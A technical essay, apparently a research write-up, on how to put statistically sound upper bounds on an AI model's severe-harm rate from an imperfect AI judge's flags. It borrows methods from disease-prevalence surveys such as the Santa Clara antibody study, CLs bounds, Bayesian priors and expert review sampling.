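| Assumed false-positive rate | Flags allowed in 10 million outputs | Chance that a harmless model passes | Chance that a model exactly at the target passes |
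|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 850 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99% | about 99,370 | 2% | below 0.1% |
| 1.00% | about 100,370 | 88% | 5% |
| 1.01% | about 101,370 | above 99.9% | 93% |

If the company knew that the false-positive rate was 1%, the 100,089 flags in the example would be within the limit, and the company could claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. If it assumed a rate of 1.01% instead, a model that should fail 95% of the time would pass 93% of the time. Handali and Pawitan warn that a programme that underestimates specificity may wrongly declare a region free of disease. The first row restates the ceiling as a cut-off. With no evidence of false alarms, the company could allow only about 850 flags, and the judge raised more than 100 times as many.

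River-blindness programmes have faced this problem. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises countries to stop mass treatment only when the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of young children with antibodies is below 0.1%, alongside a separate test of the flies that spread the parasite. Gass (2018), in *Rethinking the serological threshold for onchocerciasis elimination*, argues that current tests cannot support such a threshold, because a test can reliably measure only rates above its false-positive rate. Even with a perfect test, a programme would have to test 2,995 children and find no positives to meet the threshold. If the true rate were half the threshold, it would get that result only 22% of the time.

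Gass's rule is stricter than the arithmetic requires, but it is safer for a programme that has not measured its own test's specificity very precisely. Unnasch and colleagues cite a calculation by C. R. Katholi that a test with 99% specificity could detect a true rate of 0.1% in a survey of more than 63,000 people. That figure matches a one-sided significance test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.0% and 1.1% positives. An AI judge can label 63,000 outputs cheaply. But the calculation assumes the 1% false-positive rate is known exactly, and Gass reports that published specificities for the standard laboratory version of the antibody test range from 97% to above 99.9%.

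Biamonte, Cantey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Onchocerciasis* that an expert group convened by the WHO responded by requiring a better test, with a specificity of at least 99.8%, and assuming an easier target, a tentative threshold of 1%. One survey design they considered tests 3,000 children and continues treatment if 19 or more are positive. An area free of the disease would fail this survey 3.7% of the time if the test's specificity were 99.6%, and 18.0% of the time if it were 99.5%. They add that demonstrating a specificity of 99.8% will itself require data on thousands of people.

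*Modelling anti-Ov16 seroprevalence for the control and elimination of onchocerciasis* (Ramani, Stapley and colleagues, 2026) still gives the official threshold as 0.1% and describes it as hard to meet without near-perfect specificity. *Assessing diagnostic accuracy of onchocerciasis rapid diagnostic tests* reports that the older commercial rapid test does not consistently meet the performance requirements for decisions to stop treatment. *Assessment of multiplex Onchocerca volvulus peptide ELISA in non-endemic tropical regions* suggests following each positive result with a second test to confirm or refute it. For an AI judge, that second test would be an expert reading the flagged output.

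## Which confidence intervals hold up at very low rates?

Most of the bounds so far treat at least some of the judge's error rates as known. But a company has to estimate the flag rate, specificity and sensitivity from limited samples, so its upper bound should allow for chance error in all three. Several methods combine these errors into one interval, and their results differ most when the calibration sample contains only a handful of false alarms, as it did in the Santa Clara antibody survey.

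### The Santa Clara dispute

The first version of the survey, posted on 11 April 2020, implied that the county had more than fifty times its official count of coronavirus cases. Many researchers questioned the survey's design and confidence intervals, and on 27 April the team released a revised version with more data.

Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) later reanalysed the data in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*. Two of them had also worked on the survey. In the calibration data they take from the first version, the test was negative for 368 of 371 samples without antibodies and positive for 130 of 157 samples with them. The measured false-positive rate was 0.81%, more than half the survey's positive rate of 1.5% (50 of 3,330 volunteers). The corrected estimate is 0.85% if the volunteers are not reweighted to match the county's population.

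*Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) uses the slightly different counts given earlier, 2 false positives among 401 samples, which give a corrected estimate of 1.2%. This estimate is higher than 0.85% almost entirely because it is based on 2 false positives rather than 3.

The first version used a standard approximation called the delta method. DiCiccio and colleagues applied this method to the unweighted data and got an interval of 0.3% to 2.2%, which appears to rule out a rate of zero. But when they simulated the survey 100,000 times, intervals built this way contained the true rate only 90.4% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

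Most of the misses occur when the sample used to measure specificity happens to contain no false positives. In those cases, the estimate is furthest off and the interval is too narrow. If the test's true false-positive rate is 2 in 401, a fresh sample of 401 will contain no false positives 13% of the time. The researchers would then record a specificity of 100%, and the delta method would treat that figure as certain because the estimated standard error of a measured rate of zero is zero. With 50 positives in the survey, the interval would run from 1.3% to 2.3% and miss the true rate of 1.2%.

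### How the intervals are built

**The delta method** adds up the variance from the three samples. If N is the number of people or outputs tested, M the number of known positives and n the number of known negatives, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/N + θ̂² × Se(1 − Se)/M + (1 − θ̂)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The terms in the square brackets come from the flag rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, in that order. For the survey, the specificity term makes up more than 80% of the total and the sensitivity term less than 1%. The standard error is 0.62 percentage points, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.85% runs from −0.37% to 2.06%.

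An infection rate cannot be negative, so Cai and colleagues calculate the interval on a log-odds scale and convert it back, which gives 0.20% to 3.50%. The lower end of an interval calculated this way is always above zero, so the 0.20% is not evidence that anyone in the sample had been infected.

**The bootstrap** replaces the formula with simulation. It draws new survey and calibration results at random, treating the measured rates as the true ones, and recalculates the corrected estimate each time. The middle 95% of these estimates form the interval, which here is 0% to 1.93%. The bootstrap shares the delta method's weakness, because if the calibration sample contains no false positives, none of the simulated samples will either.

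**The Lang–Reiczigel method**, published in 2014, adds imaginary observations to the data. Each calibration sample gains one correct and one incorrect result, and the survey gains about two positives and two negatives. The method then assumes a false-positive rate of 1 in 373 for a test with no false positives in 371 samples, so it never treats the test's specificity as certain. It also shifts the centre of the interval slightly. With the delta method's variance formula, it gives an interval of roughly 0% to 1.96% for the survey, after the negative lower end is cut off at zero.

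**Exact test inversion**, the method Cai and colleagues propose, asks of every possible infection rate whether the data are compatible with it:

1. Calculate a 99.9% interval for each of the flag rate, the sensitivity and the specificity.
2. Choose a candidate infection rate, such as 2%, and list combinations of the three quantities within those intervals that would produce it.
3. For each combination, simulate the survey and the calibration samples many times. Count how often the simulated estimate is at least as far from the candidate, measured in standard errors, as the real one.
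4. Keep the candidate if this happens in at least 4.7% of simulations for any combination. The missing 0.3 points allow for the chance that one of the intervals in the first step is wrong.

The interval consists of the candidate rates that are not ruled out. Taking the most favourable combination for each candidate protects against an unlucky calibration sample, because the true specificity can be below 100% even if the measured value is 100%. The calculation takes about half a minute on a desktop computer. A quicker "hybrid" version fixes the sensitivity at its measured value. Both versions give an interval of 0% to 2.06% for the survey.

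Cai and colleagues then tested their methods on 1,000 simulated surveys per setting, with 371 known negatives as in the first version. They report the results for a true infection rate of 1.2% in most detail:

| Method | Interval for the survey | Coverage at 1.2%, specificity 99.2% | Coverage at 1.2%, specificity 99.6% | Satisfactory at 0.4%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 0.20% to 3.50% | 92.2% | 88.6% | No |
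| Bootstrap | 0% to 1.93% | 91.2% | 89.8% | No |
| Lang–Reiczigel | 0% to 1.96% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hybrid | 0% to 2.06% | 96.1% | 97.7% | Yes |
| Exact | 0% to 2.06% | 97.0% | 98.2% | Yes |

With the revised survey's 3,324 known negatives, coverage of the delta method and the bootstrap rose to between 93.6% and 97.0% at an infection rate of 1.2%. The exact method's coverage dipped to 93.2% in one setting, where specificity was 100%. That may be chance, or the simulations may have checked too few combinations for the method's guarantee to hold.

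DiCiccio and colleagues also examine projection, a cruder method with a guarantee. It calculates a slightly wider interval for each of the three rates and puts the least favourable endpoints into the correction formula. For the survey, this gives an interval of 0.1% to 2.8%. Projection intervals are on average 46% longer than the delta method's, and in simulations they contained the true rate essentially every time. DiCiccio and colleagues prefer test inversion, which they refine so that it keeps its guarantee even when it tests only a limited set of combinations.

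Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) tested the Lang–Reiczigel interval on almost a million simulated data sets in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. It performed as intended, while intervals from traditional methods contained the true rate well under 95% of the time. But they drew the true infection rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so only about 1 in 100 of their scenarios had a rate below 1%.

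*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) reports coverage close to 95% for rates from 0.5% to 2% when specificity was imperfect. But each simulated survey tested only 100 people. At a rate of 0.5%, most would include no infected person, so this is a weak test of a method meant for millions of outputs.

### What carries over to a judge

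None of these simulations tests a rate near the invented example's severe harm rate of 1 in 100,000, and even 0.4% is 400 times that rate. But the guarantee for exact inversion and projection holds at any rate. For the approximate methods, the number of false alarms in the calibration sample is a better guide to whether the intervals hold up than the harm rate is.

The example judge flags 1% of harmless outputs, so 100,000 confirmed harmless outputs would produce about 1,000 false alarms. The normal approximation works well with that many. The delta method gives a one-sided 95% bound of about 1 in 1,700, the same as the simpler calculation in the previous section, so a better interval method would not help.

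The choice matters more for the stricter judge described earlier, which catches half the harms and flags 1 harmless output in 100,000. Suppose it raises one false alarm on 100,000 confirmed harmless outputs, then flags 150 of 10 million new outputs. The delta method gives an upper bound of 1 in 23,000 on the harm rate. But even if all 150 flags were real harms, the bound would be about 1 in 29,000 after allowing for chance. The delta method exceeds that limit because it doesn't cap specificity at 100%.

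Bayer and colleagues offer a practical alternative called melding. To find the upper end of the interval, it repeatedly draws the flag rate from a distribution that leans high, and the false-positive rate and sensitivity from distributions that lean low. It puts each set of draws into the correction formula and takes a high percentile of the results. If the calibration sample contains no false alarms, the false-positive rate is always drawn as zero, so the method falls back on the ceiling. Melding kept its coverage in their simulations, but they do not prove that it always will.

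All of these methods account only for random variation in the samples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* advises evaluators to state which sources of randomness an interval covers, such as the calibration sample, the test sample or repeated runs of the judge. An interval that covers only the two samples would not account for a judge that labels the same output differently across runs.

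### The two ends of the interval

A safety claim needs only the upper end of the interval, and overall coverage does not show which end is failing. When the Santa Clara calibration sample happened to contain no false positives, the delta interval missed the true rate because it was too high. A company making the same error would overstate its harm rate. DiCiccio and colleagues confirm that the delta method and the bootstrap do not miss equally often at each end. Lang–Reiczigel intervals were too often entirely above the true rate in Bayer and colleagues' comparison, but fell entirely below it about as rarely as Bayer and colleagues' own intervals. Being too high is a serious flaw when the goal is to prove that infections exist, but it matters much less for an upper bound.

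In the survey, uncertainty about specificity mainly affected the lower end of the interval. When Cai and colleagues replaced the 371 known negatives with 3,324, of which 16 tested positive, the exact interval changed from 0%–2.06% to 0.68%–1.87%. Klumpp-Thomas and colleagues also found in simulations that intervals narrowed as known negatives rose from 100 to 1,000, and that this mattered most when infection was rare.

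The revised interval depends on the quality of the added samples as well as their number. The samples came from several sources, and critics disputed how the survey team had combined them. Cai and colleagues argue that the true specificity was probably higher than measured, because most of the false positives came from blood collected during the pandemic and may have been real infections. If so, the correction for false positives subtracted too much.

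The survey's upper end could not have risen much in any case, because its ceiling was 2.4%, the upper limit on the share of positives (1.97%) divided by the measured sensitivity (83%). But for a judge that flags 1% of harmless outputs, the ceiling is about 1,100 times the true harm rate, so uncertainty about specificity determines the upper end as well.

Low sensitivity raises the upper end in both cases because each detected harm then implies more undetected ones. With 100,000 confirmed harmless outputs, the example judge's bound is about 1 in 1,700 if it catches 90% of harms. With the same number of flags, the bound would be 1 in 950 for a judge that catches 50% and 1 in 170 for one that catches 10%. Sensitivity added almost nothing to the width of the survey's interval because tests on 157 known positives had shown that it was reasonably high. A company without such evidence cannot put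 an upper bound on its harm rate.

### Weighted samples

Evaluators often want to weight some outputs more than others. For example, if coding conversations make up a smaller share of the sample than of real traffic, each one gets a larger weight. This increases chance error, since a single positive with a large weight can change the estimate considerably.

In the Santa Clara survey, weighting raised Cai and colleagues' estimate from 0.85% to 2.80%. For the weighted rate, the delta method gives an interval of 1.18% to 3.78%, and the hybrid method gives 0.29% to 5.17%. Their exact method does not extend to weighted data, so they rely on the hybrid. In simulations with the survey's weights and a specificity of 99.6%, the bootstrap interval contained the true rate 70.5% of the time, compared with 91.1% for the delta method and 96.0% for the hybrid. At a specificity of 100%, coverage fell to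 49.9% for the bootstrap and 86.0% for the hybrid.

Bayer and colleagues find that standard methods for weighted surveys fail most badly when the rare positives are concentrated among the people with the largest weights. The sample contains few of those people, so it can easily miss every positive among them. Coverage of nominal 95% intervals could fall below 60%, even with a perfect test.

One remedy is to calculate the upper bound as if the sample contained one more positive, with the largest weight in the sample. If there are no positives, the one-sided 95% bound is three times the largest weight, where the weights sum to 1. With n equal weights, this is the familiar 3/n. If the largest weight is ten times the average, the bound is 30/n.

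This protection can make the interval much wider. Bayer and colleagues applied it to 1,281 Hispanic participants in a US antibody survey with very uneven weights and obtained an interval of 2.4% to 20.0%, while a less cautious version of melding gave 2.4% to 11.8%. They note that the narrower interval may be reasonable in that case, since the less cautious version performed well in similar simulations. For severe harm, though, a company has little reason to assume that its most heavily weighted outputs are as safe as the rest.

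### When the judge raises too few flags

The correction can also produce a negative upper bound, which is impossible. Suppose the judge flags 99,000 of 10 million outputs, and the company takes the judge's false-positive rate to be exactly 1%. Harmless outputs alone should have produced about 100,000 flags. With 90% sensitivity, the corrected estimate is −1,124 harmful outputs. Adding 1.645 standard errors, or 579 outputs, gives an upper bound of −545.

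The company should first suspect the false-positive rate. If it were 1%, a harmless model would produce 99,000 flags or fewer only about once in 1,350 attempts. A false-positive rate of 0.99% would fully explain the result. When the estimate is negative, the online calculator from Ausvet, an epidemiology company, displays "<0" instead of replacing the estimate with zero.

Chance can cause the same problem even if the false-positive rate is correct. A one-sided 95% bound can fall below the true rate 5% of the time, and for a harmless model, whose true rate is zero, that means a negative bound. A slightly less extreme result is more dangerous because it looks plausible. With 99,500 flags, the ordinary upper bound is positive but only 18 harmful outputs, or about 1 in 550,000. The judge cannot measure harm that precisely, and the bound would be that low only because the judge happened to raise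 unusually few false alarms.

Particle physicists face this problem when they search for a rare particle among many ordinary collisions that resemble it. Around 2000, Alexander Read and others developed a method called CLs for the searches for the Higgs boson at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In terms of a judge, it compares two probabilities for each candidate harm rate θ:

CLs(θ) = P(this many flags or fewer, if the rate is θ) / P(this many flags or fewer, if the rate is 0)

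The CLs upper bound is the harm rate at which the whole ratio falls to 5%, whereas an ordinary upper bound uses only the numerator. If the flag count is surprisingly low even for a harmless model, the denominator is small too, so the CLs method does not treat the low count as strong evidence against harm. The ratio is always 1 at θ = 0, so the method can never exclude zero or produce a negative bound.

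The following bounds assume 10 million outputs, 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate known to be exactly 1%:

| Flags | Corrected estimate of harmful outputs | Ordinary upper bound | CLs upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,000 | −1,124 | Negative | 1 in 36,000 |
| 99,500 | −562 | 1 in 550,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1 in 17,200 | 1 in 14,400 |
| 100,089 | 100 | 1 in 14,700 | 1 in 13,100 |
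| 101,000 | 1,124 | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 5,900 |

The CLs bound is never lower than the ordinary one, because dividing by a probability can't make the ratio smaller. When the judge raises exactly as many flags as it would on average for a harmless model, the CLs bound is about 19% higher. The method permits the bound to fall below the truth up to 5% of the time, but at the example's true rate of 1 in 100,000 this would almost never happen. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, it would happen about 4% of the time, so most of the extra caution disappears once the judge can distinguish the harm from its own false alarms.

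CLs also agrees with the rule of three. If the judge raises no flags, the upper bound on the harm rate is 3/n divided by the judge's sensitivity, however many false alarms the company expected. With an ordinary bound, the company could get a lower bound by expecting more false alarms. If it expected two and the judge raised no flags, the bound would be only 1/n divided by the sensitivity.

For a public safety claim, a 19% higher bound is worth accepting to avoid absurdly low ones. But this simple form of CLs protects only against chance, so a wrong false-positive rate can still make the bound too low. Suppose the true false-positive rate is 0.98% and the model produces 1,124 severely harmful outputs, or 1 in 8,900. The judge will raise about 99,000 flags, and a company that assumes a false-positive rate of 1% will report a CLs bound of 1 in 36,000, a quarter of the true harm rate.

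## What does a Bayesian upper bound depend on?

The simple form of CLs treats the judge's false-positive rate as known exactly. A Bayesian analysis instead uses a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the company believes about the rate before it counts any flags. It also needs a prior for the harm rate. When harm is rare, these two priors can affect the upper bound more than millions of judged outputs do.

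### The model

Gelman and Carpenter use the following model in their reanalysis of the Santa Clara antibody survey. If a judge labels N outputs and flags x of them, then in the symbols used here

x ~ Binomial(N, f), where f = θ × Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

The analyst gives θ, Se and Sp a prior each. Bayes' rule then multiplies the priors by the probability of the observed flag count:

p(θ, Se, Sp | x) ∝ f^x × (1 − f)^(N − x) × p(θ) × p(Se) × p(Sp)

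The result, called the posterior, describes what the analyst should believe after seeing the flags. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate with 95% of the posterior probability below it.

Analysts use calibration data to set the priors for sensitivity and specificity. Each prior is often a beta distribution, Beta(j, k), which carries about as much information as j past successes and k past failures. If a judge wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 confirmed harmless outputs and the analyst initially considered all values of specificity equally likely, the prior for specificity becomes Beta(991, 11). If the judge wrongly flags none, the prior still allows for some false alarms, whereas the delta method would treat specificity as exactly 100%.

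*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses beta distributions in this way for an automatic scorer that had missed no positive cases in part of its calibration data. The corrected difference between two test conditions had a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so the study did not establish which condition scored higher.

### Why judging more outputs stops helping

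Suppose the company in the invented example knows that its judge's sensitivity is 90%. It believes the false-positive rate is 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, which is roughly the precision it would get from testing the judge on 9,900 confirmed harmless outputs. It uses a flat prior for the harm rate, which treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

If the company could judge unlimited outputs, it would know the flag rate exactly. With a for the false-positive rate, the correction formula would then give

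θ = (f − a)/(Se − a)

The same flags are consistent with a false-positive rate of 1.00% and a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, or with a false-positive rate of 0.90% and a harm rate of 1 in 880. Only the prior for the false-positive rate can favour one pair over the other. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves the general result that unlimited data narrow the answer to a region, and the prior determines the probabilities within it.

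The harm rate θ can't be negative, so the false-alarm rate a can't exceed the flag rate. This removes roughly the upper half of the prior for a. The posterior for θ is therefore close to the right-hand half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1/0.89 = 0.112 percentage points. About 95% of a half bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations, so the upper bound is 0.22%, or about 1 in 450.

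With a limited number of outputs, chance variation in the flags adds to the uncertainty. If σ is the standard deviation of the prior for a, the total variance is approximately

σ² + f(1 − f)/N

Judging more outputs shrinks only the second term. The next table gives the upper bound for three values of σ, assuming that the flag rate is 1.00089% each time:

| Uncertainty about the false-positive rate (σ) | 100,000 outputs | 10 million outputs | 1 billion outputs |
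|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1 in 430 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 450 |
| 0.01 points | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 0.001 points | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 12,600 | 1 in 33,000 |

For an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, σ would have to be about 0.0042 percentage points with unlimited outputs, or 0.0028 with 10 million outputs. Reaching 0.0028 would take about 12 million confirmed harmless outputs, compared with about 7 million for the ordinary confidence bound. The Bayesian bound requires more because, like the CLs bound, it excludes negative harm rates. If the company knew the false-positive rate exactly, the flat prior would give an upper bound of 1 in 13,100, the same as CLs.

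A less accurate test can tell us more about how common a disease is if its error rates are known more precisely. *Bayesian sample size determination for estimating binomial parameters* (Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos, 1999) gives an example with an infection that affects between 0% and 10% of people. If the test's sensitivity and specificity are both exactly 90%, a survey of 1,473 people gives intervals 4 points wide that contain the true rate 95% of the time on average. If only the sensitivity is uncertain, and could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, that figure is 94.7%. But if both sensitivity and specificity could be anywhere from 90% to 100%, it falls to 61.8%, even though the test is probably better.

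The choice of prior matters even when it seems minor. Rahme and colleagues were planning a survey of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, using a test that had correctly identified 65 of 68 infected women and all 22 uninfected ones. They considered two reasonable ways to turn those results into priors, which were to add either a tenth of an imaginary observation or one full observation to each count. With the first prior, about 580 women would be enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide, but with the second, even 2,000 would be too few.

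Adding a second judge helps only to a limited extent. *Bayesian Sample Size Determination for Prevalence and Diagnostic Test Studies* (Dendukuri, Rahme and colleagues, 2004) shows that using two imperfect tests can reduce the sample a survey needs, but the priors still limit its accuracy however many people take part. Two tests provide three independent pieces of information about five unknowns, which are the infection rate and two error rates per test. Three tests would in principle be enough, but only if their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. This is doubtful for AI judges, which may all mistake the same harmless chemistry answer for a dangerous one. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that without outside calibration, if judges' errors can be related in any way, even a panel of judges can leave the true rate anywhere between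 0% and 100%.

### The Santa Clara survey again

Gelman and Carpenter analysed the survey with two sets of test data. The set from the first report includes the 401 antibody-free samples mentioned earlier (Cai and colleagues' first analysis used 371) and 122 samples with antibodies, of which 103 tested positive. The set from the revised report has 3,324 samples without antibodies, from 13 studies of specificity, and 157 with antibodies, from 3 studies of sensitivity.

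| Test data | Assumption about the test's accuracy | 95% interval for the infection rate |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Same in every study | 0% to 1.8% |
| Revised report | Same in every study | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Revised report | May vary between studies, weak priors | 0% to 16% |
| Revised report | May vary between studies, stronger priors | 0.1% to 2.1% |

The second row comes from an earlier analysis, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (Gelman, 2020), and nearly matches Cai and colleagues' exact interval for the revised data. When a survey has plenty of calibration data and the analysts agree on how to use them, the choice between Bayesian and other methods hardly changes the result.

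The last two rows come from a model that doesn't assume every laboratory's version of the test was equally accurate. It treats each study's specificity and sensitivity as draws from a common distribution and puts a prior on how widely they vary. If the typical sensitivity is 80%, sensitivities within one standard deviation could range from 60% to 92% under the weak prior.

The infection rate could be 16% even though only 1.5% of people tested positive, if the test missed most infections. The ceiling formula, f/Se, gives 16% when sensitivity is about 9%. Sensitivity was much higher in all three sensitivity studies, where the test detected 78 of 85, 27 of 37 and 25 of 35 positive samples. But three studies are too few to show how much sensitivity varies, and the weak prior allowed it to be as low as 6.5% in the Santa Clara survey.

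In an earlier analysis, Gelman used weak priors and got an interval with an upper end of 16.8%. Tightening only the prior for how much sensitivity varies between studies lowered the upper end to 2.4%. For the stronger priors in the table, Gelman and Carpenter tightened the priors for variation in both sensitivity and specificity, so that a new study's sensitivity would probably be between 78% and 87%. They consider this assumption reasonable, but the data did not establish it.

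Gelman and Carpenter argue that Bayesian analysis is not too subjective for this kind of work, because every method needs some assumption about how accuracy varies. The original survey team had assumed no variation at all, which is a much stronger assumption than either prior and is harder to notice. I find this convincing as a reason to state the assumption, but not as a reason to choose any particular one.

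### A reassuring bound without evidence

The flat prior for the harm rate is extremely pessimistic. It implies that, before seeing any flags, the company saw a 50% chance that most of its model's outputs were severely harmful. No company believes that, and it would be reasonable to choose a prior that favours lower rates. But the upper bound may then come entirely from the prior.

Suppose the company's prior for the harm rate decays exponentially from zero, with 95% of its probability below 1 in 10,000. The judge then labels 10 million outputs and raises 100,089 flags. If its false-positive rate is 1%, give or take 0.1 percentage points, the posterior upper bound is still 1 in 10,000, so the evaluation hasn't lowered the bound.

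The bound would hardly change even if the model were far more dangerous. If 1 in 1,000 outputs were severely harmful, the judge would raise about 108,900 flags. The posterior bound would rise only to 1 in 9,800, about a tenth of the true harm rate, because the company would attribute most of the extra flags to false alarms.

The next table repeats the calculation with the original 100,089 flags and different priors:

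| Prior's own 95% bound on the harm rate | Posterior bound, false-positive rate 1% ± 0.1 points | Posterior bound, false-positive rate 1% ± 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of outputs (flat prior) | 1 in 450 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the company claims an upper bound that is a tenth of the true rate of 1 in 100,000, and the 10 million judged outputs do not correct it. Expert reviews would change the bound much more. If experts reviewed a random sample of 30,000 outputs and found no severe harm, a prior bound of 1 in 10,000 would fall to about 1 in 20,000.

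An extreme prior can distort the bound even when experts review outputs directly. Kerman criticises supposedly uninformative priors that can make a near-zero rate almost certain after a single trial. One such prior, Beta(0.001, 0.001), puts nearly all its probability very close to 0% or 100%. After an expert reads one harmless output, an analyst using this prior would be 98.6% sure that the harm rate is below one in a million.

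More ordinary priors also give different upper bounds when a sample contains no harm. For the new radiology dye that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, Winkler and colleagues show that supposedly uninformative priors give upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8%. They therefore recommend a prior based on real knowledge. Their example prior has an average risk equal to the old dye's, 15 in 10,000, and a 95% upper bound of 0.75%. Updating it with the data from the 167 patients lowers the bound to 0.11%.

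That is a large improvement for so few patients, and much of it comes from the shape of the prior. The prior gives a probability of about 66% that the new dye's risk is below one in a million, although the old dye's risk was 1,500 times that level. An analyst who agreed with the average and the 95% bound might still reject the 66% figure.

### Being cautious about the prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors, have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence supports, then finds the least favourable result among all priors that fit those beliefs (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*).

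For example, suppose a company is willing to assume only that there is a 50% chance the harm rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and it wants to be 95% sure the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts half its probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other half just above 1 in 10,000. Under that prior, experts would have to read about 33,000 random outputs without finding severe harm. If the company instead used 10 million labels from a judge whose false-positive rate is 1%, give or take 0.1 points, its confidence would rise only from 50% to 50.1%.

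A prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that reusing a worst-case prior for a different claim leads to unjustified optimism. Winkler and colleagues give a similar warning using the newborn who tested positive for a rare disorder. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% using their average estimate of that rate. Assuming a high false-positive rate can be incautious because it makes a positive result easier to dismiss, and the same is true of a judge's flags.

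The choice of prior also affects how often the bounds are right. Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, simulated surveys in which some people did not respond, so the analyst needed a prior for how much nonrespondents differed from respondents. When the real differences covered the same range as the prior, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% of the time. Coverage fell to 80% when the real range was 50% wider than the prior's, and to 71% when the real difference was always at the edge of the prior's range. A non-Bayesian interval designed for the worst case within that range had coverage of 93% to 100%, but averaged 33 points wide, compared with 28 for the Bayesian interval.

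### What to report

A company that publishes a Bayesian upper bound should print the prior's 95% bound beside it. If the bound was 1 in 10,000 both before and after the evaluation, readers could see that the flags had contributed nothing. The company should also show the result with a flat prior for the harm rate, so that readers can see how much the bound depends on the optimism of the company's prior.

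A sensitivity analysis should also vary the center and width of the prior for specificity. With a flat prior for the harm rate, moving the believed false-positive rate from 1.0% to 0.9% raises the bound in the example from 0.22% to 0.31%, and moving it to 1.1% lowers the bound to 0.16%. Doubling the uncertainty in the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points doubles the bound from 0.22% to 0.44%.

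To help readers judge whether its stated uncertainty is justified, the company can convert it to an equivalent number of confirmed harmless outputs, a(1 − a)/σ². An uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points is equivalent to about 9,900 outputs, and 0.01 percentage points to about 990,000. A company that claims the smaller uncertainty after checking only 10,000 outputs should explain where the rest of its confidence comes from.

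Software can automate part of this check. Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, slightly strengthen and weaken the priors and the survey data in turn, and measure how much the posterior moves. In the model that produced the 16% upper limit, the infection rate's sensitivity was 0.102 to the priors and 0.012 to the survey data, and the software flagged a possible "strong prior / weak likelihood". The warning did not appear for the infection rate when they assumed that accuracy was the same in every study. That assumption had itself narrowed the interval, so a company also has to rerun the analysis with a model that lets the judge's accuracy vary.

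## How many flagged and unflagged outputs must experts review?

The bounds so far depend on the company's assumption about its judge's specificity. Experts can replace that assumption with evidence by reading some of the judged outputs and counting the correct flags and missed harms among them.

### The two parts of the harm rate

Every severely harmful output is either flagged or unflagged, so the severe harm rate is a sum of two parts:

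θ = f × precision + (1 − f) × m

In the invented example, the first part is 90 harms and the second is 10, both out of 10 million outputs. The equation does not include specificity, and the company already knows the flag rate f, so experts need to bound only precision and the missed-harm share m.

Suppose experts read 300 randomly chosen flagged outputs and find no severe harm. By the rule of three, the judge's precision is at most 1%. Since the judge flags 1% of outputs, flagged harms make up at most 1 in 10,000 of all outputs. Without a judge, experts would have to review about 30,000 outputs to support the same bound, so the judge seems to reduce the number of reviews a hundredfold.

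But the figure covers only flagged harms. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that reading flagged items alone cannot put a useful limit on how much a filter has missed. Their proof compares two possible worlds with the same flagged items. In the second, every unflagged item is relevant (here, harmful). Experts who read only flagged items would see the same thing in both worlds, so a bound that is valid in both must allow for every unflagged item being harmful.

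Even if experts reviewed every flagged output in the example, found all 90 flagged harms, and so knew exactly how much flagged outputs add to the harm rate, harmful unflagged outputs could still make up anything up to 99% of all outputs. No company believes that all its unflagged outputs are harmful, but that is because of what it believes about the judge's sensitivity, which flagged outputs alone cannot confirm.

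### One bound for both groups

Suppose experts read n₁ flagged and n₀ unflagged outputs, each chosen at random from its group, and find no severe harm. With p for precision, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)^n₁ × (1 − m)^n₀

Requiring this chance to be at least 5% and taking logarithms, as for the rule of three, gives approximately

n₁p + n₀m ≤ 3

The two terms are the average numbers of harms that experts would find in each group. The harm rate can be written using the same two terms:

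θ = (f/n₁) × n₁p + ((1 − f)/n₀) × n₀m

Here f/n₁ is the share of all outputs that each flagged review represents, and (1 − f)/n₀ is the share that each unflagged review represents. The two averages can add up to at most 3, so θ is highest when all of that 3 falls in the group whose reviews represent more outputs:

θ ≤ 3 × the larger of f/n₁ and (1 − f)/n₀

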